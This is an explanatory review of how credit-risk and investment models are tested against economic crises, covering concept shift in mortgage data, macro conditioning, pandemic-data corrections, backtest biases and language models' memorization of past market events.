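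These results are evidence against a warning from three bank risk managers in March 2020 that the rankings of machine-learning models could collapse in a recession. According to Albanesi and Vamossy, the conventional credit score got worse at ranking borrowers in 2007–09. Its Gini coefficient was about 0.81 overall and fell during the crisis, while their model's stayed at about 0.86. But they retrained their model every quarter, which few lenders do. The crisis also looks mild in their data. The default rate among all borrowers rose only from 32.5% to 35.9%, partly because many were already in default at the start, and 93% of those remained in default.

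Mortgage default rates changed much more. Lesnik and Schäfer (2025), in *Probabilistic Rule Models as Diagnostic Layers*, compared loans from the second quarters of 2006 and 2010 in data from the mortgage agency Fannie Mae. The default rate fell from 2.88% to 0.58%, mainly because lenders turned away risky applicants after the crisis. A lender might have assumed that a model from 2006 would overstate every borrower's risk in 2010.

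For borrowers with credit scores below 706, the actual default rate was 6.36% in 2006 and 2.77% in 2010. The 2006 model understated the 2010 rate, predicting 2.4%. Because the model applies the 2006 relationships to the 2010 borrowers, the fall from 6.36% to 2.4% is covariate shift, the result of lenders choosing safer people. The remaining 0.37 points are concept shift, meaning that people with the same recorded characteristics had become riskier. This split is approximate, since lenders may also have become stricter about things that the data don't record.

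Lesnik and Schäfer fitted 15 simple rules to the difference between the 2006 model and a 2010 model to find out which borrowers' risk had changed. People with low scores and people with high debts relative to their income had become riskier than the old model predicted. Loans that were small relative to the value of the house had become safer.

### Training on a mixture of good and bad years

If a model fails because it was trained on only one kind of economy, the natural remedy is to train it on several. Hua Kiefer of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures US bank deposits, and the economist Tom Mayock tried this in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?* (2020), using millions of servicing records for mortgages from 2004 to 2016. According to regreport.info's *Paper implies ‘significant source of risk’ for lenders (especially fintechs) from instability*, they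 found that accuracy fell rapidly when they trained a model in one kind of economy and tested it in a very different one. This happened with both logistic regression and machine learning, and it was not unique to the housing boom of the early 2000s.

Data from a wide mix of economic conditions partly solved the problem for the traditional statistical models but generally did not help the machine-learning methods.

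Kiefer and Mayock looked for the cause in the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of US families. A credit score or income figure at application is useful because it helps predict what will happen to the borrower later, such as a loss of income. They found that the relationship between application data and these later events changes over time. Applicants with the same file may be unlikely to lose their income in one decade and quite likely to in the next. This change is a form of concept shift, and a lender could not detect it from the application data alone.

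One possible reason for the difference between the two types of model is that a flexible model can learn a separate pattern for each kind of year in its training data, and those patterns may not recur, whereas a logistic regression has a single set of weights that must work tolerably well in all of them. This explanation would fit Hand's argument that the extra accuracy of complex models comes from details that don't last. It would also mean that reweighting helps less with the models that lenders increasingly use.

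### Putting the economy into the model

Another approach is to include the state of the economy in the model itself, which is known as macro conditioning. Tan (2026), in *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring*, tested a new way of doing it. The model keeps a running summary s of each borrower's payment record. In simplified form:

sₜ = a × sₜ₋₁ + c × xₜ

Here x is how far behind the borrower is in month t, c is the weight of that month, and a is the fraction of the earlier summary that carries over. Normally a and c are constants, but with macro conditioning they depend on the national unemployment rate and the one-year change in house prices.

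Suppose a borrower is one payment behind in one month and up to date for the next two. With a = 0.5 and c = 1, the summary goes from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. If high unemployment raises a to 0.8 and c to 2, the summary goes from 2 to 1.6 to 1.28. After two months, the missed payment counts about five times as much as in good times. A set of boosted trees then combines these summaries with facts such as the credit score and the size of the loan. The design guarantees that falling further behind never improves a borrower's score, whatever the state of the economy, because bank supervisors expect this of credit models.

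Tan used a sample of 300,000 Fannie Mae loans from 2004 to 2010. One year into each loan, the model predicts whether the borrower will be 90 days late within the next 24 months. The default rate rose from 1.3% for loans from 2004 to 9.8% for those from 2007. Without macro conditioning, a model trained on loans from 2004–05 still ranked crisis loans well, with an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.885 when Tan split the loans at random.

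The next table gives the gain from macro conditioning for different training and test years. Each range covers two or more runs with different random starting points.

| Training loans | Test loans | Gain in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 2007–09 | 0.004 to 0.009 |
| 2004–05 | 2007–09 | 0.015 to 0.021 |
| 2004–06 | 2007–09 | 0.009 to 0.012 |
| 2015 | 2017 | 0.005 to 0.006 |
| 2015–16 | 2020–21 | 0.004 to 0.005 |

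The gain was positive at all three crisis cutoffs and by far the largest at the middle one. Tan's explanation is that a model can learn how the economy matters only if the economy varies in its training data. Loans from 2004 alone include too little variation. Loans from 2006 already include the start of the crisis, so the ordinary model has learned some of the economy's effect and there is less room for improvement. In the mild shift from 2015 to 2017, the gain was about a quarter of its size in the crisis.

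The dates of the outcomes suggest that the models with later cutoffs gained more because they were trained on defaults from the recession itself. A loan from December 2005 reached the age of one year in December 2006, and its outcome was not final until December 2008, so the training data at the middle cutoff include defaults from the worst months of 2008. A lender could not have had that model in time to score the 2007 loans during 2008. Only the model with the 2004 cutoff, where every outcome was final by the end of 2007, could have been finished before the test began, and it has the smallest gain. Tan guarded against this problem in the pandemic test by leaving out all loans from 2017 to 2019.

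The result held in the crisis test on loans from Freddie Mac, the other big mortgage agency, with gains of 0.006 to 0.013, but in the pandemic test the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The method is also sensitive to chance. When Tan used a single set of boosted trees, six of ten crisis runs showed a clear gain and three showed a clear loss. The gains became consistent only after Tan averaged five sets.

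How the economic data entered the model made a large difference. When Tan gave the boosted trees unemployment and house prices as extra columns, the AUC rose by 0.017 in the random split but fell by 0.002 in the crisis. A decision tree splits the data at thresholds, and it can only learn thresholds within the range of its training data. Unemployment in the training years was between 4.4% and 5.6%, so a tree trained on those years treats 10% unemployment the same as 5.6%. The running summary uses smooth functions that continue beyond the training range. Extending beyond that range doesn't always help. A version that used the calendar date instead of economic data lowered the AUC by between 0.021 and 0.046 in the crisis, because it extended the trend of the boom years.

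Most of the gain in crisis AUC came from getting the relative risk of different years right, which is closer to calibration than to discrimination. The crisis AUC pools loans from 2007, 2008 and 2009, so missing differences in risk between those years lowers the pooled AUC even if the model ranks borrowers perfectly within each year. When Tan replaced the national economic series with state-level ones, there was no clear improvement in ranking among borrowers from the same year. Tan didn't test calibration directly.

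Tan calculates that if a lender approved the safest 80% of the crisis loans, macro conditioning would prevent between 9 and 21 defaults per 10,000 approvals. At 90% approval, the benefit could be zero. But a real lender has to choose among the people who apply this month and can't swap a 2007 applicant for a 2009 one. A better estimate of a whole year's risk would therefore help more with setting interest rates and reserves than with choosing borrowers.

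Kiefer and Mayock trained machine-learning models on more varied years, which generally didn't help. Tan found that variation did help a model whose structure ties each month of payment history to the economy of that month. This difference in structure may explain the different results. It seems that neither varied data nor economic variables are enough by themselves for tree-based models. The evidence is still thin, because both studies rely heavily on the same mortgage crisis, and its millions of loans amount to far fewer independent cases.

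### Correcting the pandemic record

The pandemic gave developers a second crisis to train models on, but relief measures distorted the default data. Many lenders let borrowers pause their payments, and the government sent people money. In Tan's data, 0.68% of mortgages from 2020 and 1.00% of those from 2021 defaulted, compared with 0.83% to 0.89% of those from 2015 and 2016. A model trained on these figures without adjusting for the relief would predict that mass unemployment barely affects mortgage defaults.

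Developers have usually either left out 2020 and 2021 or included them unchanged. Breeden (2025), in *Normalizing Pandemic Data for Credit Scoring*, proposes a correction instead. It splits the log-odds of default into three parts:

log-odds of default = F(age of the loan) + G(date of origination) + H(calendar month)

F captures the tendency of loans to go bad at certain ages, G captures the quality of the borrowers who took out loans at a given time, and H captures everything that affected all borrowers in a given month, including layoffs and relief. Since a loan's age is the current date minus its origination date, the data can't determine all three trends. Breeden therefore assumes that H has no long-run trend, which is reasonable for data that cover several recessions.

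The next step is to fit the credit score to data with one row per loan per month, with F and H as fixed additions to the log-odds. The score then measures only how a borrower's risk differs from that of others with the same loan age in the same month. If relief halved everyone's odds of default in one month, a group that defaulted at a rate of 1% that month would count as having a risk of about 2% in normal times. The correction needs no data on unemployment or relief. This helps because the usual link between unemployment and default had broken down.

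Breeden tested it on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages from Fannie Mae, training on one two-year period and testing on the others. In calm years it made little difference. For 2020–21 it raised the Gini coefficient by an average of 0.28, from about 0.45 to 0.74, and the gain on Freddie Mac loans was nearly as large. Boosted trees and logistic regression gave almost the same results.

Most of this very large gain probably comes from hindsight. Breeden estimated H from the full history, including the test period, and used the actual values of H in the test. A lender in early 2020 would have had to guess them. Breeden attributes the gain to better training, because H is the same for all borrowers in a given month and so cannot change how they rank within that month. But a model from 2016–17, which had no pandemic data to correct, gained just as much in 2020–21, from 0.46 to 0.73. In 2018–19 it scored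 0.59 with or without the correction. More likely, the scores rose because the test pools months from across 2020 and 2021, and the corrected scores already reflect which of those months were bad. Tan's study shows the same effect on a smaller scale.

The fairer question for a developer today is whether the correction makes pandemic data useful for training. The tables in the version that Breeden prepared for a conference in Edinburgh help to answer it. They give the Gini coefficients of models from 2020–21 data in other years:

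| Test period | Without correction | With correction | Corrected model from the test period itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–17 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 2018–19 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| 2022–23 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.54 |

The correction made little difference, and the pandemic model did worse in each period than a model trained on data from that period. The Edinburgh version nevertheless states that the corrected pandemic model outperformed the others in every period. The tables show that even the uncorrected model lost only a few points, so pandemic data are less harmful than many developers feared, at least for ranking mortgage borrowers.

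A single value of H for each month also assumes that relief helped everyone about equally. Breeden found no significant differences between groups with different credit scores, but British data suggest that this doesn't hold everywhere. Rau and Shuaib (2022), in *Do loan default risks change during stress periods?*, studied 591,400 loans from 2017 to 2021 on a UK peer-to-peer platform, which matches borrowers with individual lenders. Borrowers could take payment holidays, pausing repayments and putting off default. The share who did so rose steadily with their predicted risk of default, then jumped where that risk was about 50%. Relief therefore altered the record most for the people whose outcomes were hardest to predict, and applying the same correction to everyone can't undo that.

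The same study found that total debt and the age of the borrower's accounts remained the most important predictors through the pandemic, but defaults on short loans became harder to predict. Rau and Shuaib think this is because short loans have higher monthly payments relative to income, so a sudden loss of pay does more damage, and nothing in the application predicts that loss. A model with ten inputs also beat one with 45 in most quarters.

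### Waiting for defaults to arrive

A researcher testing a model on 2008 already knows which borrowers defaulted, but a lender in the middle of a recession has to wait to find out. If default means being 90 days late within 24 months, someone who loses their job in mid-March and misses the April payment can't appear as a default until about July. The 2020 US recession was over by the end of April, so even without any relief, its first defaults would have appeared in the data only after it ended. The full default rate for loans from March 2020 was not known until March 2022.

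Lenders can't solve this by training a model on the outcomes they have so far. Suppose 5% of borrowers will default, at an even pace over 24 months. After six months, the lender has seen 1.25% default and would have to count everyone else as a good payer. A model trained on those figures would underestimate the risk by three-quarters.

In the meantime, lenders check whether their current customers still resemble the ones on whom they built the model. The usual tool is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides customers into bands, for example by credit score, and compares each band's share at development, e, with its share now, a:

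PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

By the usual rule of thumb, which du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*, set out, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. Here is an invented example with three bands:

| Band | Share at development | Share now | Contribution to PSI | Default rate |
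|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.041 | 10% |
| Medium risk | 50% | 50% | 0 | 4% |
| Low risk | 30% | 20% | 0.041 | 1% |

The index is 0.08, below the usual alarm level. Expected defaults rise from 4.3% to 5.2% because more customers are in the high-risk band. This is covariate shift, and the model's predictions account for it.

If a recession also doubles the default rate in every band, defaults rise to 10.4%, twice what the model predicts, but the index is still 0.08 because its formula uses only the share of customers in each band. If the rates doubled but the mix of customers stayed the same, defaults would rise from 4.3% to 8.6% and the index would be zero. The PSI can therefore detect covariate shift but not concept shift, which the mortgage studies suggest is a large part of what goes wrong in a crisis.

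The index also becomes infinite if a band that had customers when the model was developed is now empty. Its thresholds are the same for a hundred customers as for a million, although chance alone produces larger values in small samples. Standard statistical tests, by contrast, can flag very small changes when the sample is large. In one example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers goes from 50% to 50.5%, and a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test rejects the hypothesis that the population is stable. They suggest a simpler measure, the overlap between the two distributions, which is 90% in the three-band example. It is easier to explain to managers but, like the index, compares only the mix of customers.

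Credit models can also raise false alarms. If a new lender checks everybody's credit file for a marketing campaign, every customer gains an extra credit enquiry. A model that treats recent enquiries as a sign of trouble will then move people into riskier bands, although their finances have not changed.

A rise in interest rates can have the reverse effect. Du Pisanie and colleagues point out that lenders' models for predicting who will catch up on overdue payments may look stable while higher rates or inflation make it harder for the same customers to pay.

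## How a backtest is built and how it misleads

Researchers test a new investment model with a backtest because it has usually not been used to manage money, whereas they can test a credit model on actual loans. They pick a past date, use the model to choose a portfolio from what investors knew then, calculate what that portfolio would have earned, and move on to the next date. The result looks like a track record, but each step can inflate it beyond what an investor could have achieved.

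### The steps of a backtest

*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) describes its steps in enough detail to serve as an example. In its system, BlindTrade, four language-model agents score S&P 500 stocks every day. Other components combine the scores and divide the money among 20 stocks.

A backtest starts with a list of the assets that the model could have bought on each date. A list of today's companies leaves out the ones that failed. This error, survivorship bias, is largest in a crisis because more companies fail then. Suppose 100 banks exist before a crash, ten go bankrupt and the other 90 lose 40% of their value. An investor who held equal amounts of all 100 loses 46%, but a backtest on the survivors shows a loss of 40%. BlindTrade avoids this error by using the actual members of the index on each day from January 2020 to August 2025.

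Testing on famous stocks causes a similar error, because most of them became famous by rising in price. Li, Wang and Ma (2026), in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, used five very large US companies because language models were likely to have memorized their histories. Holding one of them, Nvidia, from 2010 to 2020 turned $100,000 into about $1.4 million. A model that favored well-known technology companies would do well on such a list even if it had no skill at picking stocks.

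Next, the backtest has to withhold each piece of data from the model until the day it was published, or the results will have look-ahead bias. US output for the first quarter, for example, is published after 31 March and later revised. The first official estimate for the final quarter of 2008 showed output shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8%, and later revisions put the rate above 8%. A model that receives the revised figure in January 2009 is using information about the severity of the recession that nobody had at the time.

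The researcher then trains the model on one period, tests it on a later one and moves both periods forward, as Albanesi and Vamossy did with their credit model. The gap between training and testing should be at least as long as the forecast horizon, as it was in their tests. If a model learns to predict returns over the next 21 trading days, a training example from 30 September uses returns from October, so a test that starts on 1 October overlaps with the training data.

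Jeon and Lee trained BlindTrade on data up to September 2024, tuned it on the last three months of that year and tested it from 2 January to 1 August 2025. They kept only the features of the language models' output that were still informative on holdout data (data set aside for testing), and elsewhere they call 2025 their holdout period. If they chose the features using the 2025 data, they designed the system partly on the same data they used to test it.

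Trading costs can turn a good result into a bad one. In BlindTrade, every trade costs 0.1% of its value. When Jeon and Lee put equal amounts into the 20 highest-scoring stocks, the portfolio turned over 139% of its value a day, which cost about 35% a year, and the Sharpe ratio was −1.17. A version that had learned to trade slowly turned over 1.7% a day, which cost about 0.4% a year, and had a Sharpe ratio of 1.08. A fixed charge is probably too low in a crash, when the gap between buying and selling prices widens.

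Finally, the researcher compares the model with simple rules. The full BlindTrade system had a Sharpe ratio of 1.40 in the test, compared with 0.64 for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and 0.97 for the best simple rule, which ranked stocks by recent gains and volatility. BlindTrade's maximum drawdown was also much larger, at about 32% against 19% for the index fund, because its design kept it fully invested in 20 stocks at all times.

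### How little one year shows

A Sharpe ratio from a backtest is an estimate, and its sampling error is large. If a strategy's annual returns have volatility σ, their average over T years has a standard error of σ/√T. The Sharpe ratio divides the average by σ, so σ cancels:

standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio ≈ 1/√T

After one year, the standard error of an annualized Sharpe ratio is about 1, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.5 could easily show anything from −1.5 to 2.5. It would take 16 years of data to cut the standard error to 0.25, which would put 0.5 two standard errors above zero. Daily data don't help much, because the precision of the average return depends on how many years the data cover, not on how many prices they include. These figures assume that returns are independent from one day to the next.

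BlindTrade's test lasted 145 trading days, or 0.58 years, so the standard error of its Sharpe ratio is about 1.3. The ratio itself, 1.40, is therefore only about one standard error above zero. Jeon and Lee report a much smaller margin, ±0.22, but this is the spread across 20 runs with different random starting points. All 20 runs beat the index fund, but they are far from independent because they all traded the same 145 days. BlindTrade's Sharpe ratio was 0.76 higher than the index fund's, but the standard error of that difference would be about 0.8 even if their returns had a correlation of 0.8.

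The error is even larger for a single crisis. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from the two months of the 2020 US recession has a standard error of about 2.4.

### The best of 100 worthless strategies

Researchers rarely test only one strategy. Suppose someone tests 100 strategies, none with any skill, and reports the best. Each estimated Sharpe ratio is then a random draw around zero. If the draws are independent, the probability that all 100 fall below x standard errors is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is one half at x = 2.46, so the best draw has a median of 2.46 standard errors. Its mean is 2.51.

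The table converts this into the Sharpe ratio that a researcher should expect from the best of several worthless strategies.

| Strategies tried | Best draw, in standard errors | Sharpe ratio, 1 year | Sharpe ratio, 5 years | Sharpe ratio, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 1.03 |

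Every change of prompt, model or random seed is another trial, so researchers testing language models can easily run many trials without noticing. Each combination of settings tried during tuning also counts. Jeon and Lee used an automated search to choose BlindTrade's settings on three months of data, over which a Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 2. Similar strategies have correlated results, though, so 100 variants of one idea may amount to only 10 or 20 independent trials.

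The deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado proposed in 2014, corrects for this. It starts from the Sharpe ratio that luck alone would produce:

SR₀ = spread of the Sharpe ratios across all trials × expected best of N standard normal draws

It then measures how far the winner's Sharpe ratio, SR, lies above this threshold:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + ((g₄ − 1)/4)SR²)]

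Here n is the number of returns, and the Sharpe ratios are per period, for example per day. Skewness, g₃, is negative if large losses are more common than large gains. Kurtosis, g₄, is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if extreme returns are common. A result above 0.95 passes at the usual 5% level.

Suppose the best of 100 strategies has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years. The standard error is 0.45, so the result is 3.4 standard errors above zero and, judged on its own, looks almost certain to be real. But if the trials differ only by chance, the threshold SR₀ is 1.12. The result is only 0.8 standard errors above that, and the DSR is about 0.80, which fails.

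Calculating the deflated Sharpe ratio (DSR) requires an honest count of the trials, which only the researcher can supply. It also uses the skewness and kurtosis of the backtested returns. A strategy that sells insurance against market crashes earns a small, steady income but loses a great deal in a crash. If the data contain no crash, the backtest won't show that loss, and the strategy can pass with a very high DSR.

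Bailey and three co-authors also devised a measure called the probability of backtest overfitting. To calculate it, a researcher puts the returns of all the strategies in a table, with a row for each date, and cuts the rows into 16 blocks. For each of the 12,870 ways to choose eight blocks, the researcher finds the strategy that did best in those eight and looks up its rank in the other eight. The probability of overfitting is the share of choices in which that strategy ranks in the bottom half. For worthless strategies it should be about 50%.

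If one block holds a crisis, then in half of the splits the winner is chosen using only calm blocks and tested on data that include the crisis. This check is useful, but it covers only the crises in the table.

### Counting the days when losses exceed the forecast

Some investment models forecast risk as well as return, and banks have to test these forecasts. The usual forecast is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, here 1%. The test counts exceptions, the days on which the loss was larger than forecast. A correct model should average 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days.

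The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, divides the counts into traffic-light zones. Under its original 1996 rules, a bank multiplied its VaR by three to find the capital it needed. The multiplier rose through the yellow zone to four in the red zone. The table gives the chance of landing in each zone for a correct model and for one whose forecast is exceeded twice as often as it should be. It assumes that exceptions are independent.

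| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Correct model (1%) | Model with twice the exceptions (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 10.8% | 53.1% |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.02% | 3.0% |

A model that is wrong by a factor of two therefore still has a 44% chance of being green.

Kupiec's test, named after the economist Paul Kupiec, puts the same count into a formal statistic. With x exceptions in n days and a promised rate p, it is

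LR = −2 ln[(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ pˣ / ((1 − x/n)ⁿ⁻ˣ (x/n)ˣ)]

The top of the fraction is the likelihood of the data under the promised rate, and the bottom is the likelihood under the observed rate. The test rejects the model at the 5% level if LR is above 3.84. Over 250 days at p = 0.01, three exceptions give an LR of 0.09 and the model passes, while seven give 5.5 and it fails. Zero exceptions give 5.0, which also fails, because the forecast looks too cautious. The test may therefore lead a bank to lower its estimate of risk after a very calm year.

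Suppose a portfolio has a daily volatility of 1%, and the model correctly sets VaR at 2.33%. In a calm year it has two or three exceptions, which puts it in the green zone and passes Kupiec's test. Then a crisis triples the volatility to 3%. A loss of 2.33% is now less than one standard deviation, and about 22% of days exceed it. Unless somebody updates the model quickly, it has about 13 exceptions in 60 trading days, enough for the red zone.

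A better model might have raised its forecast as soon as the crisis began. In the calm year, both models would have made the same forecasts, so counting that year's exceptions could not have shown which was better. The count also doesn't reflect the size of losses (a 2.4% loss and a 12% loss each count as one exception) or whether exceptions fall on consecutive days, as they tend to in a crash.

### Language models have read about past crises

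All of these methods assume that the model wasn't trained on information about what happened next. A researcher can ensure this with an ordinary statistical model by leaving out later data, but a language model has learned from text about the years in the backtest. FINSABER, a framework for long backtests, guards against survivorship bias and misdated data. Li, Wang and Ma point out that it cannot remove knowledge already in the model.

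A model's memory of past markets can be precise. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the closing level of the S&P 500 on specific days. The model's training data end in October 2023. Its average error was 0.61% for dates from 1990 to September 2023 and 16.9% for later dates. When shown a day's front-page headlines from *The Wall Street Journal* without the date, the model named the right year 98% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time.

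Giving the model the two previous days' closing levels cut its error after the cutoff to 0.64%, almost as low as before the cutoff. Repeating yesterday's level usually gives a small error, so this result isn't evidence of foresight. The direction of the day's move is a better test, and the model got it right 81% of the time before the cutoff and 54% after.

Models also mix up what people knew at different times. Crane, Karra and Soto (2025), in *Total Recall?*, asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 for the first published estimates of US output growth. Its answers were close to a weighted average of the first estimates (about two-thirds) and the revised figures (about one-third). For a typical past date, it was also likely to treat some major economic data as available before their release. A backtest can release every figure on the correct date and still have this problem, because the model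 also draws on data it learned in training.

A model's memory of past crises can affect its answers even in tasks that don't look like forecasts. Lopez-Lira and colleagues use the example of rating the tone of a 2007 article about housing. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might rate it as optimistic, while one also trained on text about the 2008 crisis might rate it as negative.

In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) found something similar in Llama 2, a model from Meta. They gave it the opening of 1,000 earnings calls, in which company managers present their results to investors. The calls took place between September and November 2019. The researchers asked for each company's risks in 2020 and instructed the model to use only information available at the time of the call. COVID-19 appeared in 6.8% of the answers, although the term didn't exist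 when the calls took place. Without the instruction, the share was 12.2%.

The name is the most obvious sign of hindsight, but answers that don't include it can be affected too. Llama 2 mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak in 8.0% of its answers about 2020, but in only 2.2% when it read earnings calls from 2018 and listed risks for 2019. An answer that warned of supply-chain trouble would look like good judgement, and nobody could tell whether the model had inferred the risk from the call or recalled it from its training data.

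A model's recall of company outcomes may also be strongest for crisis years. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) measures the probability a newer Llama model assigns to a definite answer, rather than "unknown", when asked to recall a company's outcome. For earnings calls, the average was highest in 2020, at about 0.050, with a second peak of about 0.045 in 2008. Both figures are low, and 96% of calls scored below 0.2. But if the pattern holds for other models, backtests are least trustworthy for crisis periods.

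### Before and after the training cutoff

The obvious solution is to test a model only on dates after its training cutoff. *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, October 2025) compared five published trading agents before and after the cutoff. In these systems, a language model reads market information and decides what to buy or sell. All five used GPT-4o and traded stocks from the NASDAQ-100, an index dominated by technology companies. The period before the cutoff was April to September 2021, when the market rose by about 13.8%, and the period after it was July to December 2024, when the market rose by about 13.4%.

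Sharpe ratios fell by between 51% and 62% after the cutoff, and total returns by between 50% and 72%. Such falls would be expected if the agents had been relying on memory, but chance could also explain them. A Sharpe ratio measured over half a year has a standard error of about 1.4, and the difference between two such periods has a standard error of about 2, so a 60% fall from 2.0 to 0.8, for example, would be well within chance. All five agents declined, but they used the same model in the same markets, so their results are not independent. Sarkar and Vafa also warn that one period may be harder to predict than another, and similar market returns don't rule this out.

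A training experiment in *Profit Mirage* is more convincing on the cause, because the models' apparent skill clearly came from having seen the answers. The researchers trained two small language models on financial news and prices from 2020 to 2022, then tested them on the first half of 2022, which was part of that data. Accuracy rose from 52% to 72% for one model and from 55% to 77% for the other, but it fell by 22% and 18% on data they had not seen.

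Neither trading period in *Profit Mirage* included a crisis, so the study can't show how the agents behave in one. This is a general problem with testing on data from after a model's training cutoff. The United States had no recession between GPT-4o's cutoff and the middle of 2026. In BlindTrade's test period, the index fund's worst fall was 19%, just short of a bear market. A researcher who wants to test a recession or a long crash has to use one that is covered in the model's training data.

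It can also be hard to know when the safe period begins. *HindsightBench* (2026) estimates a model's knowledge cutoff from its behaviour on dated tasks instead of relying on the developer's stated date. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that *HindsightBench* found the knowledge of 2026 models ended three to six months before the stated date. An error in that direction only wastes some usable months. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) still recommends the model's release date as the safer starting point, because stated cutoffs are vague.

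A short backtest after a model's training cutoff does not validate a long one before it. Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that a test on a small post-cutoff sample can easily fail to detect a large memory effect. They argue that if the post-cutoff sample is big enough to be informative, it should be the main test.

### Masking names and dates

The easiest fix is to tell the model to ignore later events, but this does not work. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, it correctly identified whether quarterly growth exceeded 2.5% in 97.6% of cases before 2010 and 98.0% after. Even a drop in accuracy would have proved little, because the model might only have been imitating a worse forecaster.

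Masking removes the names and dates that could trigger a language model's memory, but the model can often infer what was removed. In Sarkar and Vafa's tests, GPT-4 identified 70% of companies from earnings calls with the company name removed, and 61% when product names were also removed. Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked the names, numbers, places and dates in an earnings call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen, and GPT-4o still identified the company, quarter and year.

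Crises are probably even harder to disguise, because few periods look like the spring of 2020, even with the dates removed. If the researcher blurs the market and unemployment figures enough to hide the year, the model no longer has the information it needs to give good advice.

Masking doesn't always lower returns. Ren and colleagues describe an earlier study by Paul Glasserman and Caden Lin in which GPT-3.5 rated the tone of news headlines. On headlines from the model's training period, trading on the ratings earned more when the company names were hidden. Apparently, the model's general associations with the companies distorted the ratings more than its memory of later events improved them.

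BlindTrade replaces company names with codes. Jeon and Lee checked its predictions by randomly shuffling the scores among stocks. The scores had a weak link to later returns, a rank correlation of 0.015, which vanished after shuffling. This confirms that the scores contained some information. But the link would vanish whether that information came from memory or analysis, so the check can't distinguish between them.

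### Models that stop at a given year

Another fix is to train a separate model for each year, using only text from before that year ended. *DatedGPT* (2026) is a family of twelve such models with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Trading on the models' signals from news headlines gave a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 with no look-ahead. Models trained on text from the outcome period did better by 0.264 percentage points for each standard deviation of the signal.

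Ren and colleagues report a lower figure for a similar family, ChronoGPT-Instruct, which had a Sharpe ratio of 0.95, compared with 1.53 and 1.76 for two unrestricted models. They conclude that at least 54% to 62% of the apparent predictability was genuine. The unrestricted models may also have been better at reading, in which case memory explains even less of the gap.

Other results suggest that the bias is sometimes small. *Point-in-Time Encoders for Earnings Calls* (2026) cites a study whose cleanest test found no evidence that access to future information improved a portfolio's returns. The size of the bias seems to depend on the task, and recalling one company's return on the day after a headline is much harder than recalling that the market crashed in 2008.

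Dated models are the soundest option for testing advice on a past crisis, but their small size is a serious limit. Each DatedGPT model has 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns, and *Fake Date Tests* notes that all such models are several orders of magnitude smaller than modern ones. In *Why know-it-all LLMs make second-rate forecasters*, Jeff Shen of the asset manager BlackRock likens the approach to training a model to the level of a high-school student. A test of a small model on events in 2020 is therefore weak evidence of the advice a leading chatbot would give.

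The other limit is the range of years. DatedGPT's earliest cutoff is 2013, so researchers could test its models on the pandemic and the rate rises of 2022 but not on the financial crisis. Models with earlier cutoffs would have less text to learn from. Sarkar and Vafa add that the training text must not be selected with hindsight, for example by including only articles about companies that survived.

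### Changing the history

Counterfactual data test whether a model's predictions depend on the information it is given. *Profit Mirage* altered the information given to five agents, for instance by removing an earnings report or replacing a price history with a random one. Between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions stayed the same. Heavy reliance on memory would have this effect, but so would a fixed bias in favor of a company such as Nvidia, and some predictions would stay the same by chance.

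The same researchers built a system called FactFin to fix the problem. Its language model writes the code for a trading strategy instead of deciding on trades itself, and the system searches for versions of the strategy whose decisions change when the data change. The share of unchanged predictions fell to between 24% and 34%. From July 2024 to June 2025, after the cutoff, FactFin had a higher Sharpe ratio than nine other systems on each of six assets.

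That test covers one year, in which five of the six assets rose by between 28% and 70%. It also doesn't measure whether a strategy reacts to the data correctly. A strategy that traded on meaningless price fluctuations would do well on this measure of memory.

Counterfactual data could be more useful for crises than for ordinary trading, because a researcher can invent a crash that the model has never read about. But nobody knows what the right decision would have earned unless the researcher also invents what happens next.

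### Bringing out the memory to remove it

In May 2026, Li, Wang and Ma proposed a method called FinCAD that doesn't require retraining the model. A language model writes its answer one piece at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next piece a score. FinCAD calculates these scores twice. One set comes from the normal prompt, with the stock, the date and the financial data. For the other, it leaves out the data and tells the model to recall what happened. An automated search chooses the wording that best brings out correct memories. The method then subtracts one from the other:

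adjusted score = (1 + α) × score with data − α × score from memory

Suppose "buy" leads "sell" by two points with the data and by three points from memory alone. If α is 1, the adjusted lead is 2 × 2 − 3 = 1 point, and the probability of choosing "buy" over "sell" falls from 88% to 73%.

The strength of the correction, α, varies by stock and date. It is high when the model is more confident about a date than it usually is about that stock, which suggests that it memorized a specific outcome. If the model is equally confident on every date, its confidence probably just reflects a general bias in favor of the company, and α stays low.

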